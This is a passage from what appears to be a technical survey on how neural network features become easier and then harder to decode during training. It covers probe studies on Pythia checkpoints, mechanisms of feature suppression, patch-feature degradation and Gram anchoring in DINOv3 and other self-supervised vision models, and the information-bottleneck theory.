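| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
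|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy on the verb test had passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and then remained stable, but the model kept changing how it solved the task. The "man" feature became almost irrelevant and later mattered again, which comparing only the first two checkpoints would not have shown. A small share means only that a feature affects the choice of verb less than it does at another checkpoint, and a probe might still detect it easily. The estimates also use gradients to approximate the effect of removing a feature.

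### Whether abandoned statistics remain decodable

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) tested whether a model still represents a statistic after it stops using that statistic to make predictions. At 19 checkpoints each of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, the study measured how far the model's predictions were from those of unigram, bigram and trigram models of Wikipedia text. It also trained linear probes on every layer to read n-gram statistics, such as the log-frequency of the current token, and scored the probes by selectivity.

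The models' predictions came closest to those of the unigram model at step 256 in Pythia-410M and step 128 in Pythia-1B, then moved away. The probe scores rose to a plateau and stayed there, so frequency did not become harder to decode after both models stopped predicting by it.

However, the model's output shows whether it uses frequencies to predict the next token, while the probe decodes the frequency of the token the model has just received. A model could represent whether the current word is rare without representing the frequencies of all the words that might follow in an equally accessible form.

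Wang and colleagues also measured whether the training loss was still sensitive to the directions that the probes used. The gradient of the loss shows how small changes to a representation would affect the loss. If a probe uses $k$ directions out of $d$, and these contain a share $\pi$ of the gradient's squared length, their measure is

$$\mathrm{OE} = \log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d}.$$

Random directions would give a value of 0 on average, and a value of 1 means twice the share they would give. Wang and colleagues subtract the value for a probe trained on the control task and call the result Concept Energy. For token frequency at the third layer of Pythia-1B, Concept Energy peaked early, fell, and then rose again, ending high long after the model's predictions had moved away from the unigram model. Frequency may therefore still contribute to the model's more complex predictions. Wang and colleagues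 caution that Concept Energy does not show that a model relies on a concept. Showing that would require changing the representation and measuring the effect on the output.

A probe can also decode information before the model uses it well in its outputs. In Pythia-410M, a probe for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, while the model's own accuracy on subject–verb agreement improved fastest around step 1,400.

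The n-gram stages therefore explain changes in a model's predictions well, but they don't explain most declines in probe accuracy. In the one direct test, the abandoned statistics remained decodable. The timing doesn't fit either, because Pythia's predictions begin to move away from unigrams within a few hundred steps, whereas its lexeme accuracy tended to decline over a series of measurements that runs to step 111,000. The gradual decay of the random network's features and the shift from word-piece detectors to grammatical ones both last long enough to account for that decline.

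## How training suppresses features the objective does not reward

Probes could still decode token frequency from Pythia models after the models stopped basing their predictions on it. Other features do fade, including many that a network has before any training. A common explanation is that training weakens whatever doesn't help reduce the loss, which it can do in three ways. In passive shrinkage, weight decay steadily reduces the weights that carry the feature. In active suppression, the feature causes errors, so gradient updates remove it. In crowding out, useful features grow until the old one is small by comparison.

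### Passive shrinkage

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. If the learning rate is $\eta$, the decay strength is $\lambda$, and a weight gets no gradient from the loss, then after $t$ steps

$$w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\, w_0.$$

A learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1 are plausible values for a large language model, and their product is 0.00001. The weight then halves about every $\ln 2 / 0.00001 \approx 69{,}000$ steps. Over 143,000 steps, the length of Pythia's training run, it would fall to 24% of its starting size. It would shrink somewhat less if the learning rate decreased during the run. Weight decay shrinks useful weights at the same rate, but gradients keep restoring them. The formula applies to optimizers that keep weight decay separate from the gradient, such as AdamW. The original Adam optimizer rescales the two together,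 so a weight with no other gradient can shrink much faster.

Ge and colleagues found that features present in Pythia's random starting weights decayed gradually over training, which would fit this slow pace. But the other two routes could produce the same curve.

Shrinking a feature does not by itself reduce a linear probe's accuracy. Suppose a property adds $+s$ or $-s$ to a representation, and the probe multiplies this by a weight $v$. If $s$ halves, a refitted probe can double $v$ and make the same predictions. Without noise, accuracy would be 100% even if $s$ shrank a millionfold.

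Real representations also vary for other reasons, and this variation need not shrink along with the feature. If it acts like Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best possible accuracy is $\Phi(s/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives this accuracy for a feature that starts at $s = 1$.

| Training steps | Feature size $s$ | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with $\sigma = 0.5$ |
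|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 97.7% |
| 69,000 | 0.5 | 100% | 84.1% |
| 139,000 | 0.25 | 100% | 69.1% |
| 208,000 | 0.125 | 100% | 59.9% |

A shortage of labelled data can also make a small feature hard to find. With fewer examples than dimensions, many probes fit the training data perfectly, and the usual training methods favour one with small weights. A small feature needs a large weight, so the probe may rely on larger features that happen to match the labels.

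Experimenters often penalize large probe weights, which has a similar effect even with plenty of data. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\rho v^2$ to the squared error, where $v$ is the probe weight, so the probe recovers only a fraction $s^2/(s^2+\rho)$ of a noise-free signal. With $\rho = 0.01$, shrinking the feature's scale $s$ from 1 to 0.1 lowers this fraction from 99% to 50%. The weakened prediction still has the correct sign, but accidental correlations with larger features can more easily reverse it.

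### Active suppression

An irrelevant feature $b$ can do harm if it reaches the output. Suppose the network multiplies $b$ by a weight $e$ to form its hidden representation, and the output layer multiplies the result by a weight $r$. If $b$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and is unrelated to the correct answer, it adds

$$(re)^2\sigma^2$$

to the average squared error. With $e$ fixed at 1, a variance of 1 and the same learning rate of 0.0001, gradient descent halves $r$ about every 3,500 steps, some 20 times faster than weight decay would.

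The error depends only on the product $re$, where $e$ is the weight that encodes the feature in the hidden representation and $r$ is the output weight, so training can remove the error by shrinking either one. If the steps are small, gradient descent keeps $e^2 - r^2$ constant. Starting from $e = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, $r$ goes to 0 while $e$ falls only to $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$. The network stops using the feature, but a probe on the hidden representation can decode it about as well as before. Starting from $e = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, $e$ goes to 0 instead, and the feature disappears from the hidden representation.

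*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) isolates active suppression in small networks with entangled features, which share directions in the representation. The experiment started with 30 networks whose output layers had already learned to suppress a feature called B. It then trained the encoder, which computes the hidden representation, for another 5,000 steps under three conditions.

| What the training involved | Size of B's encoder weights afterwards |
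|---|---|
| The 15 other outputs, with B present in the inputs | 0.0025 |
| The 15 other outputs, with B set to zero | 0.2000 |
| B's own output only | 0.1756 |

Setting B to zero left its encoder weights unchanged, so weight decay cannot explain the near-total loss in the first condition. B faded because it interfered with the other outputs. A linear probe's AUROC for B, the chance that it ranks a random example with B above one without it, was also 0.194 lower in the first condition than in the second. Nonlinear information about B survived on clean inputs, which means that much of the loss came from B being re-encoded rather than erased.

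### Crowding out

A feature's share of the variance can also fall without the feature shrinking. If it has size 1 and the other features have a combined size of 3, it accounts for 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, of the variance. If the others grow to 10, its share falls to about 1%. Many networks rescale their representations to a roughly constant length, so growth in the other features also makes this one smaller in absolute terms. The effect on a probe is then the same as that of passive shrinkage and depends on noise, data and regularization.

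In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained an MLP with two separate outputs. The easy output reported the value of a single binary input, and the hard one whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The network learned the easy output almost immediately and the hard one slowly, and ended with perfect test accuracy on both. The variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned it, particularly while accuracy on the hard output was rising fastest. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, accuracy on the easy output stayed perfect but accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. Recovering the hard output took at least four directions.

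Shifting the representation along the hard feature's direction flipped the hard output without changing the easy one, so the network was still using the hard feature. A feature can therefore be useful even if it accounts for only a small share of the variance. The experiment also shows that useful features can keep growing when accuracy no longer requires it, which is necessary for crowding out. It doesn't show an unrewarded feature becoming harder to decode, because the objective rewarded both features.

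### Shape, colour and texture before and after training

Measuring suppression directly requires knowing which features are irrelevant. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images that each combined an independently chosen shape, texture and colour. They trained two kinds of image classifier, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to recognize one of these properties, then fitted linear probes for all three. In a second dataset, each image showed a large letter built from small copies of another letter, so the large letter was the shape and the small letter was the texture.

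Much of this information was already decodable from untrained networks. Probes on an untrained AlexNet's last convolutional layer decoded colour perfectly, shape less well and texture least well. For the letters, they decoded both shape and texture with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training made the target property easier to decode unless accuracy was already at the ceiling. It made the other properties harder to decode, but accuracy for them stayed above chance.

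Training sometimes suppressed features that predicted the label. When shape and colour predicted the label equally well, AlexNet came to represent colour almost perfectly, but shape became harder to decode than before training at two of the layers. In other runs, Hermann and Lampinen made a second property match the target only some of the time. This second property was usually no easier to decode than in the untrained network, and often harder, until the match rate reached 90%.

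These comparisons are between the untrained network and the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so they show a decline from a high start rather than a rise and fall. The networks were also trained with weight decay, and the results do not distinguish among the three routes.

*Shape or Texture* (2021) examines 18 checkpoints of ResNet-50 over 90 passes through ImageNet. The number of dimensions that encode texture fell during training, while the number that encode shape rose only slightly. The shift was faster on a version of ImageNet that replaces natural textures with those of paintings, where texture is a poor guide to the category. However, a probe might decode texture equally well from fewer dimensions.

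### A rise and fall with a known cause

Hermann and Lampinen also found that a feature became easier and then harder to decode in a five-layer MLP trained on strings of 32 binary inputs. Two features independently predicted the label. The easy feature, which a linear layer could compute, matched the label 65% of the time. The hard feature depended on whether two inputs differed, and matched the label 90% of the time. Before training, a probe decoded the easy feature with about 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's accuracy spiked early in training, then declined as the network learned the hard feature, but remained above chance. The network's reliance on the easy feature followed the same pattern. These curves are averages over five runs.

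Learning a better feature can remove most of the reward for an earlier one, even if the data stay the same. On its own, the easy feature reduces uncertainty about the label by 0.066 bits. Once the network has the hard feature, the easy one reduces the remaining uncertainty by only 0.024 bits, because most of what it predicts is now redundant. The easy feature can still adjust the network's confidence, but ideally it should never overturn a prediction based on the hard feature.

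This mechanism could operate in language models, where late features often improve on earlier ones. But the evidence comes from a small network trained on 256 examples, and the features were far simpler than parts of speech or semantic roles.

### Probes on networks that memorize wrong labels

Random labels are another way to change what the objective rewards. A network can at first reduce its loss by learning the true categories, but it can eliminate the loss only by also memorizing the wrong labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained seven combinations of image classifier and dataset at corruption levels from 0% to 100%. At 80% corruption, each training image had an 80% chance of getting a random label, which left 72% of labels wrong in a dataset with ten categories. At checkpoints throughout training,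 they fitted probes to hidden layers using the same corrupted labels and tested the probes on correctly labelled images.

Two of the three probes were linear. One was ordinary logistic regression, and the other represented each category by a single direction and chose the direction closest to the image's representation. The third probe was nonlinear and represented each category by a subspace of several directions.

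With 20% to 80% of the labels corrupted, the network's test accuracy rose to an early peak, then fell as the network memorized the labels. The subspace probe's accuracy mostly rose with the network's, but on the best layers it then fell less steeply and leveled off higher. The single-direction probe often leveled off higher still, especially with many wrong labels. In most cases, though, the accuracy of logistic regression on at least one or two layers fell along with the network's. ResNet-18 was an exception, and the subspace probe's accuracy on its earliest layer stayed nearly flat.

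The companion paper, *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025), reports accuracies at the end of training. The table shows those for an MLP on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with the subspace probe on its best layer.

| Corruption level | Network | Probe fitted to corrupted labels | Probe fitted to true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 97% | 97% |
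| 40% | 73% | 96% | 97% |
| 60% | 54% | 95% | 96% |
| 80% | 32% | 83% | 96% |

The network's accuracy peaked early, at above 90% for all four levels of label corruption. With fully random labels, it ended at chance, about 10%, yet a probe fitted to the true labels still reached 95%. The effect was weaker for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At 80% corruption, the network scored 20%, a probe fitted to the corrupted labels scored 44%, and a probe fitted to the true labels scored 66%.

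Most of the MLP's lost accuracy therefore comes from how its output layer uses the representation. When Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the output layer's weights with the category directions from their linear probe, test accuracy late in training improved in most cases without retraining. They suspect that logistic regression does worse because it is optimized to reproduce the wrong labels. If so, its decline is partly due to the labels used to fit it, and fitting it with true labels would make the digits look much better preserved.

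The probe accuracies are probably somewhat inflated, because the best layer was chosen by test accuracy. MNIST is also so easy that probes do well even on untrained networks. At 80% corruption, a subspace probe fitted to corrupted labels was more accurate on the untrained MLP than on the trained one. High probe accuracy at the end of training therefore shows that the information survived, but not that training created it.

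In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a network trained with noisy labels. As the network's test accuracy fell, a linear probe's accuracy on clean labels leveled off at a higher value. But the categories needed more dimensions to remain separable after random projection, so the representation was becoming less robust.

Linear-probe accuracy also fell in an MNIST network before grokking, a delayed jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. It fell even though the probed property, the digit's identity, was what the objective rewarded. The network had starting weights more than four times their usual size and only 1,000 training images, and the decline disappeared under standard training. A falling probe score can therefore reflect a poor training set-up, and does not by itself show that a property was irrelevant.

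### Neural collapse

Suppression has a limiting case in classifiers that keep training after they have fitted every training example. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan et al., 2020) reports that the last-layer representations of images in the same category then move closer and closer to their average. The measure is

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

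where $C$ is the number of categories, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within categories, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance between category averages, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalized matrix inverse. The value falls as differences within categories become small relative to differences between them.

If the variation among last-layer vectors within each class reached zero, every training image of a cat would have the same vector. No probe of any kind could then decode from that vector whether the cat was black or white, and its best prediction would be the more common colour for cats. Earlier layers could still contain the information. A property that differs between categories, such as whether the animal can fly, would remain decodable to the extent that the category predicts it.

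*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) explains that idealized models typically collapse completely with any regularization, whereas the deepest layers of real networks only show reduced variation. Small differences within a category can therefore survive, and a sensitive enough probe might decode them. Language models are further from complete collapse, because the next token is rarely certain and they normally cannot predict all their training text perfectly.

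### Which irrelevant features survive

Networks can retain features they do not need. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, irrelevant shapes, colours and textures could all still be decoded above chance. They were easiest to decode at the last convolutional layer and became harder through the layers after it, so a layer's distance from the output helps predict how well irrelevant features can be decoded.

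Hermann and Lampinen suggest that how easily a feature can be decoded before training might also predict how well it survives when it is irrelevant to the task. When two features predicted the label equally well, their networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order in which probes could decode these features from untrained networks.

Training also suppresses simple features less than combinations of them. In the binary experiments, probes decoded a single input with around 80% accuracy even when the feature it belonged to had no relation to the label, but complex combinations of those inputs were hard to decode. When the easy feature had suppressed the hard one, even nonlinear probes trained on 2,048 examples decoded the hard one only slightly better than linear probes did.

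Whether a feature fades also depends on interference. In *Hidden not Deleted*, B faded only when its presence in the inputs disturbed other outputs. If a feature has its own direction and the output layer ignores it, gradients do little to remove the feature. Weight decay can still shrink it, but this takes tens of thousands of steps.

Few properties of text are irrelevant in this sense, because grammar, topic and names all help to predict some tokens. This is consistent with the steady scores for most properties in the MultiBERTs. Suppression is a better explanation when a property has lost most of its usefulness, either because a feature learned later predicts the same tokens better or because the layer is too close to the output for other tokens to use the property.

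## Image models whose patch features degrade while classification improves

The clearest large-scale example of a property becoming easier and then harder to decode comes from image models trained without labels. As training continues, these models get better at classifying whole images, while linear probes get worse at identifying what each patch (a small part of the image) shows. Researchers have found this decline in models with up to 7 billion parameters, even though part of the training objective applies directly to patches.

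### Whole-image vectors and patch vectors

Most of these models are vision transformers. They cut an image into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and compute a vector for each patch, as a language model does for each token. They also add a class token, an extra position that doesn't correspond to any patch. Its vector draws on all the patches and summarizes the whole image.

In self-supervised training, a network learns from images alone. One such method, DINO, uses a student network and a teacher network whose weights are a running average of the student's. The two networks receive different crops of the same photograph, and each converts its class-token vector into probabilities over thousands of learned categories. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, so the student has to represent what different crops have in common, such as the kind of object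 or scene.

A second method, iBOT, adds a loss for individual patches. It hides some patches from the student, which must predict the teacher's output at those positions. Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 models train on the sum of the two losses, plus a third term, with a tenth of the weight, that spreads the vectors of different images apart.

To test the class-token vector, researchers train a linear probe to classify photographs from ImageNet. They test the patch vectors with semantic segmentation, in which a linear probe assigns a category such as "cat", "sofa" or "background" to every part of the image. The usual score compares the region the probe marks with the correct one. For category $c$ it is

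$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in at least one region}}.$$

Suppose a cat covers 100 pixels and the probe marks 120 pixels as cat, 80 of them correctly. The score is 80/(100 + 120 − 80), or 57%. The average of this score over all categories is the mean intersection over union, or mIoU.

### The decline in DINOv3

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters for 1 million iterations, with a constant learning rate after warm-up. ImageNet accuracy rose throughout, but segmentation on Pascal VOC, a set of labelled photographs, got worse after about 200,000 iterations and ended below its early level. Segmentation also got worse after about 200,000 iterations in a model with about 1.1 billion parameters, while its ImageNet accuracy kept rising.

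The change is visible in the cosine similarity between one patch's vector and that of every other patch in the image. At 200,000 iterations, the patches similar to the chosen one formed a smooth, well-defined region. By 600,000 iterations, many unrelated patches were also similar to it. Over the same period, the patch vectors became more similar to the class-token vector. The lengths of the patch vectors stayed stable, which distinguishes this problem from a known defect in which a few patches acquire abnormally long vectors.

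Siméoni and colleagues describe the balance between the two losses as unstable, with the whole-image representation dominating as training progresses. A calculation shows how this could make a patch probe less accurate. Suppose each patch vector has length 1 and is the sum of a part shared by the whole image and a local part perpendicular to it. If the shared part accounts for a fraction $s$ of the squared length and the class-token vector points in the shared direction, the cosine similarity between the patch and class-token vectors is $\sqrt{s}$, and the local part has length $\sqrt{1-s}$. When the similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the local part shrinks from 0.87 to 0.60. As with other features that training crowds out, a probe can compensate for the smaller signal only if the noise shrinks too.

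The patch loss may do little to prevent this, because its targets come from the teacher's patch vectors and become less local if those vectors do. Siméoni and colleagues also trained smaller models, with 21 million to 0.8 billion parameters, using the finished 7-billion-parameter model as a fixed teacher, and saw no such decline in the patch features. That fits the explanation, although most of these students were also smaller than the models that had shown the decline.

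### Gram anchoring

Their remedy, Gram anchoring, pulls the similarities between patches back towards those of an earlier checkpoint. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\rVert_F^2.$$

Each row of $X_S$ is the student's vector for one patch, scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ contains the corresponding vectors from the earlier checkpoint, called the Gram teacher. Multiplying $X_S$ by its transpose gives the Gram matrix, a table of the cosine similarities between all pairs of patches, and $X_G$ gives a second table in the same way. The loss adds up the squared differences between the two tables. If a patch on a cat's ear and a patch on the sofa behind it had a similarity of 0.1 at the earlier checkpoint and have 0.6 now, each of the pair's two entries adds $(0.6-0.1)^2 = 0.25$ to the loss.

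The loss constrains only the similarities between patch vectors, so the vectors themselves can keep changing as long as those similarities stay the same. For example, rotating all the student's vectors together would leave the loss unchanged.

Siméoni and colleagues introduced this loss after 1 million iterations, when the patch vectors had already deteriorated. Segmentation improved substantially within 10,000 iterations, which suggests that much of the information had survived. They replaced the Gram teacher every 10,000 iterations with the current running-average teacher, which by then had better patch vectors.

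They also varied the checkpoint that served as the first Gram teacher. In some runs, they gave the teacher images at twice the normal resolution and shrank its grid of patch vectors to match the student's, which made the similarities smoother. The table shows results on ImageNet, the segmentation dataset ADE20k and a test of estimating distances in indoor scenes, which is scored by error, so lower is better.

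| Gram teacher | Resolution for Gram teacher | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k mIoU | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.2% | 50.3% | 0.307 |
| 200,000 iterations | Normal | 88.0% | 53.6% | 0.285 |
| 200,000 iterations | Double | 88.0% | 55.7% | 0.281 |
| 100,000 iterations | Double | 87.9% | 55.7% | 0.284 |

A Gram teacher from 1 million iterations gave worse results because its patch similarities had already deteriorated. The benefit therefore depends on the early similarities themselves. If the loss only slowed further change, a teacher from any checkpoint would work equally well. Doubling the resolution added 2.1 points, so some of the gain may come from giving the student finer detail than it had at its peak, rather than from restoring what it had lost.

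With Gram anchoring, ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the model could classify images well without degraded patch vectors. Gram anchoring also made the iBOT loss fall faster and had little effect on the DINO loss. The original objective seems to have allowed the patch vectors to drift with little improvement in the loss.

### Sixteen training methods

*Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in much smaller models. Dai and colleagues retrained networks with 16 self-supervised methods, most of them for 800 passes through ImageNet, and at regular intervals trained linear segmentation probes on the last layer. On four datasets, the final checkpoint generally scored below the best one. They call this self-supervised dense degradation. "Dense" tasks are those that need an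 answer for every part of an image.

When Dai and colleagues both trained and tested DINO on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, mIoU still fell from 36.3% at its best to 32.3% at the end of training. Using different photograph collections for training and testing therefore does not explain the decline.

Patch features can degrade even without a whole-image loss overpowering a patch loss. Segmentation declined in DINO, which has no patch loss, and in I-JEPA, which predicts the vectors of hidden regions and has no whole-image loss. The imbalance that Siméoni and colleagues describe may explain the decline in DINOv3, but the declines in DINO and I-JEPA must have other causes.

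Dai and colleagues identify two. In DINO, the categories became harder to separate. Patches of the same category were getting closer together more slowly than the distance between categories was shrinking, so the categories overlapped more. In MoCo v3, which learns to tell different images apart, the patch vectors collapsed into fewer dimensions. They measured this with the effective rank,

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j},$$

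where the singular values $\sigma_i$ describe how far the vectors extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of their sum and the others for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Short additional training runs supported this diagnosis. Rewarding a higher effective rank raised MoCo v3's score on Pascal VOC from 49.1% to 52.3%, but raised DINO's only from 56.6% to 56.9%. Rewarding class separation raised DINO's score to 57.4%, but MoCo v3 collapsed completely when trained with that reward alone.

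The decline also occurred in depth estimation and in tracking objects through videos. It was smaller when Dai and colleagues trained the whole network on the segmentation task instead of freezing it, and DINO's score on Pascal VOC fell by only 1.4 points. The features may still have contained the information in a form that a linear probe decoded poorly, or the network may have relearned it from the labels. MoCo v3's score still fell from 57.3% to 18.1%, so its late checkpoints were a poor starting point even for further training.

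### Choosing a checkpoint without labels

If the last checkpoint is not the best, developers need a way to find a better one, and labelled segmentation data are expensive. Dai and colleagues therefore propose an estimate that uses no labels, the dense representation structure estimator:

$$\mathrm{DSE} = M_{\text{inter}} - M_{\text{intra}} + \lambda M_{\text{dim}}.$$

The method runs 2,048 training images through the network and groups the patch vectors into clusters, which stand in for the unknown categories. $M_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance from a patch vector to the nearest centre of another cluster, $M_{\text{intra}}$ is the average radius of a cluster, and $M_{\text{dim}}$ is the effective rank. The factor $\lambda$ scales the effective rank so that it varies across checkpoints as much as $M_{\text{inter}} - M_{\text{intra}}$ does. The method then selects up to three checkpoints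 with the highest local peaks in the estimate.

Choosing checkpoints this way improved mIoU by an average of 3.0 percentage points over the final checkpoint. Choosing them with labelled data improved it by 3.6 points but took almost 100 times as much computation. The table shows how much the gain on Pascal VOC varied.

| Training method | Final checkpoint | Selected checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 5.9% | 42.0% |
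| DINO | 45.8% | 56.3% |
| I-JEPA | 52.6% | 59.3% |
| BYOL | 45.4% | 51.1% |
| iBOT | 64.4% | 66.8% |
| SwAV | 55.6% | 56.0% |
| Barlow Twins | 51.4% | 51.6% |

MoCo v3 accounts for more than a third of the total gain over all methods and datasets. Without it, the average gain is about 2.0 points. Nine of the 16 methods gained less than one point on average. The best of many checkpoints cannot score below the last one, so gaps of a few tenths of a point could be noise, especially as Dai and colleagues report no error bars. The evidence for a real decline is strong for about six methods and weak for the rest.

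The estimate also tracks some methods much better than others. Dai and colleagues compared its ranking of checkpoints with the ranking by actual score, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.57, so the estimate ordered about 78% of checkpoint pairs correctly. For DINO, however, $\tau$ was between 0.00 and 0.15 on three of the four datasets. The selected DINO checkpoint was still much better than the last one on Pascal VOC, presumably because finding one good checkpoint is easier than ranking them all.

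### Replications and rival explanations

Several papers from 2026 report the same kind of decline. In *CODI*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small DINOv2-style model on ImageNet for 1 million iterations. Its score on Pascal VOC fell from 69.4% at 625,000 iterations to 68.3% at the end, while its ImageNet accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.9%. The drop is small and comes from a single run. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a decline at larger scale, with a different training method. Without a regularizing term, the patch vectors of a large vision transformer became more and more uniform across the image after 250,000 iterations. With the term, the model scored 2.7 points higher on ADE20k.

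*CODI* also gives a reason for caution about MoCo v3, the most extreme case among the 16 methods. It reports that a MoCo v3 model of the same size, trained for 300 passes through ImageNet instead of 800, scored 61.7% on Pascal VOC, more than 50 points higher. The two papers' DINO scores differ by only about four points, so the longer training or some detail of the reimplementation is a more likely cause of the gap than differences in testing.

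The explanation in *CODI* seems almost the opposite of the one in *DINOv3*. The class token collects information from patches through attention, which gives patch $i$ a weight $\pi_i$. If $v_i$ is what that patch contributes and $g$ is the gradient of the whole-image loss at the class token, then

$$\nabla_{v_i}\mathcal{L} = \pi_i\, g.$$

A patch that gets little attention therefore gets little training signal from the whole-image loss. Attention concentrates on distinctive details such as an animal's eyes, and segmentation errors were most common in the patches with the least attention. On this account, many patches receive too little information about the whole image, whereas in *DINOv3* patch features become too similar to the whole-image representation.

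The remedy changes the student's target for each hidden patch to a mixture of 90% the teacher's output for that patch and 10% its output for the whole image. This raised the final segmentation score on Pascal VOC from 68.3% to 73.1%, which is evidence against the idea that any movement towards the whole-image vector is harmful. Raising the whole-image share to 50% reduced the score to 60.5%. Segmentation thus seems to improve when patches carry some information about the whole image and worsen when they carry too much, which makes the two accounts easier to reconcile.

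Further controls suggest that the content of the added signal matters. In shorter runs, the ordinary method scored 61.4% and mixed targets scored 65.2%. Mixing in the output for a random other image gave 62.1%, and making the patch targets as uncertain as the mixed ones, but without whole-image information, gave 62.9%. Dai and colleagues also trained the finished small model for another 100,000 iterations, which raised its score to 70.2% with Gram anchoring and 71.4% with mixed targets. These are final scores, so they do not show whether a model trained with mixed targets from the start also peaks early.

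*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tests the role of the training views more directly, using images with known underlying properties. The paper counts a run as declining if its probe score ends at least 0.07 below its peak. With the default settings, nine of ten runs declined. When the two views of an image only partly shared their shape, none did, so the decline depended on what the objective allowed the network to match between views. Under another setting, declines were uncommon within 300 passes through the data but occurred in every run of 1,000 passes, so a method that seems to avoid the decline may not have been trained long enough to show it.

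*HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tumour tissue rather than ordinary photographs, also uses Gram anchoring for the final 20,000 steps of training. Its Gram teacher comes from step 200,000, before the model's patch vectors began to degrade.

But restoring segmentation does not restore everything a patch vector once contained. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared vision transformers of four sizes trained with DINO alone and with DINO plus iBOT. iBOT's patch loss improved segmentation at every size. In the two smaller models, however, it made patches harder to match between an image and an enlarged crop of it, and matching often got worse late in training. With DINO alone, matching generally improved or held steady. In these models, local detail declined late in training when the patch loss was added, so the whole-image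 loss alone is unlikely to explain the decline.

In the two larger models, the patch loss improved matching, but colour, edges and texture became harder for a linear probe to decode at the last layer. Weng and colleagues point out that a nonlinear probe might still find this information. Segmentation scores may not show this decline because every part of a building gets the same label, so a probe can score well without distinguishing a window from the wall around it.

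Gram anchoring also had mixed effects in their experiments. In one smaller model, a Gram teacher trained with both losses raised matching accuracy from 24.8% to 30.1%, and one trained with DINO alone raised it to 40.8%. In one larger model, the DINO-only teacher made colour and texture easier to decode but matching less accurate. The method preserves whatever similarities the Gram teacher has, including defective ones.

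The larger models lost colour and texture mostly in their deepest layers, and some of these properties became slightly easier to decode in earlier ones. The segmentation curves for DINOv3 and the 16 methods come only from the output layer, so some of the apparent decline could be a shift to earlier layers, as in the multilingual model XLM-R.

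## The information-bottleneck theory and the dispute over a compression phase

The image models lose particular kinds of information, such as local detail. Under the much broader information-bottleneck theory, networks in general first learn to predict labels and then spend most of training discarding information about their input. If that were true, many properties should become easier and then harder to decode, and the later decline would mean the network had erased information. The evidence comes almost entirely from small classifiers, and since 2017 researchers have argued about whether the second phase is real or a product of how they measure it.

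### The objective and the information plane

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a general method for summarizing data. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label and $T$ a summary of $X$, such as the activations of one layer. The best summary minimizes

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term is the number of bits that $T$ keeps about the input, and the second is the number it keeps about the label. The constant $\beta$ sets how much a bit about the label counts relative to a bit about the input.

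Suppose the input is one of 4,096 equally likely patterns, split evenly between two classes, so identifying it takes 12 bits. A summary that copies the input keeps 12 bits about it and 1 bit about the label, for a score of $12-\beta$. A summary that records only the class scores $1-\beta$, and one that records nothing scores 0. Recording only the class is best when $\beta$ is above 1, recording nothing is best when it is below 1, and copying is never best. When the labels are partly random, keeping more detail can be best at larger $\beta$, and the best summaries form a curve showing the tradeoff between keeping less information about the input and keeping more about the label.

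The ordinary training loss for a classifier depends only on how well it predicts the label. It has no term for $I(X;T)$, so it does not directly penalize a layer for retaining information about the input. Tishby and Zaslavsky nevertheless suggested in 2015 that the layers of a trained network should come close to the best possible trade-off between discarding information about the input and keeping information about the label. They proposed plotting each layer in the information plane, with $I(X;T)$ on the horizontal axis and $I(T;Y)$ on the vertical one. During training, a layer moves up as it gains information about the label and left as it loses information about the input. Voita and colleagues later used the same theory to interpret the loss of token identity across the layers of a next-token model.

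### The experiment of 2017

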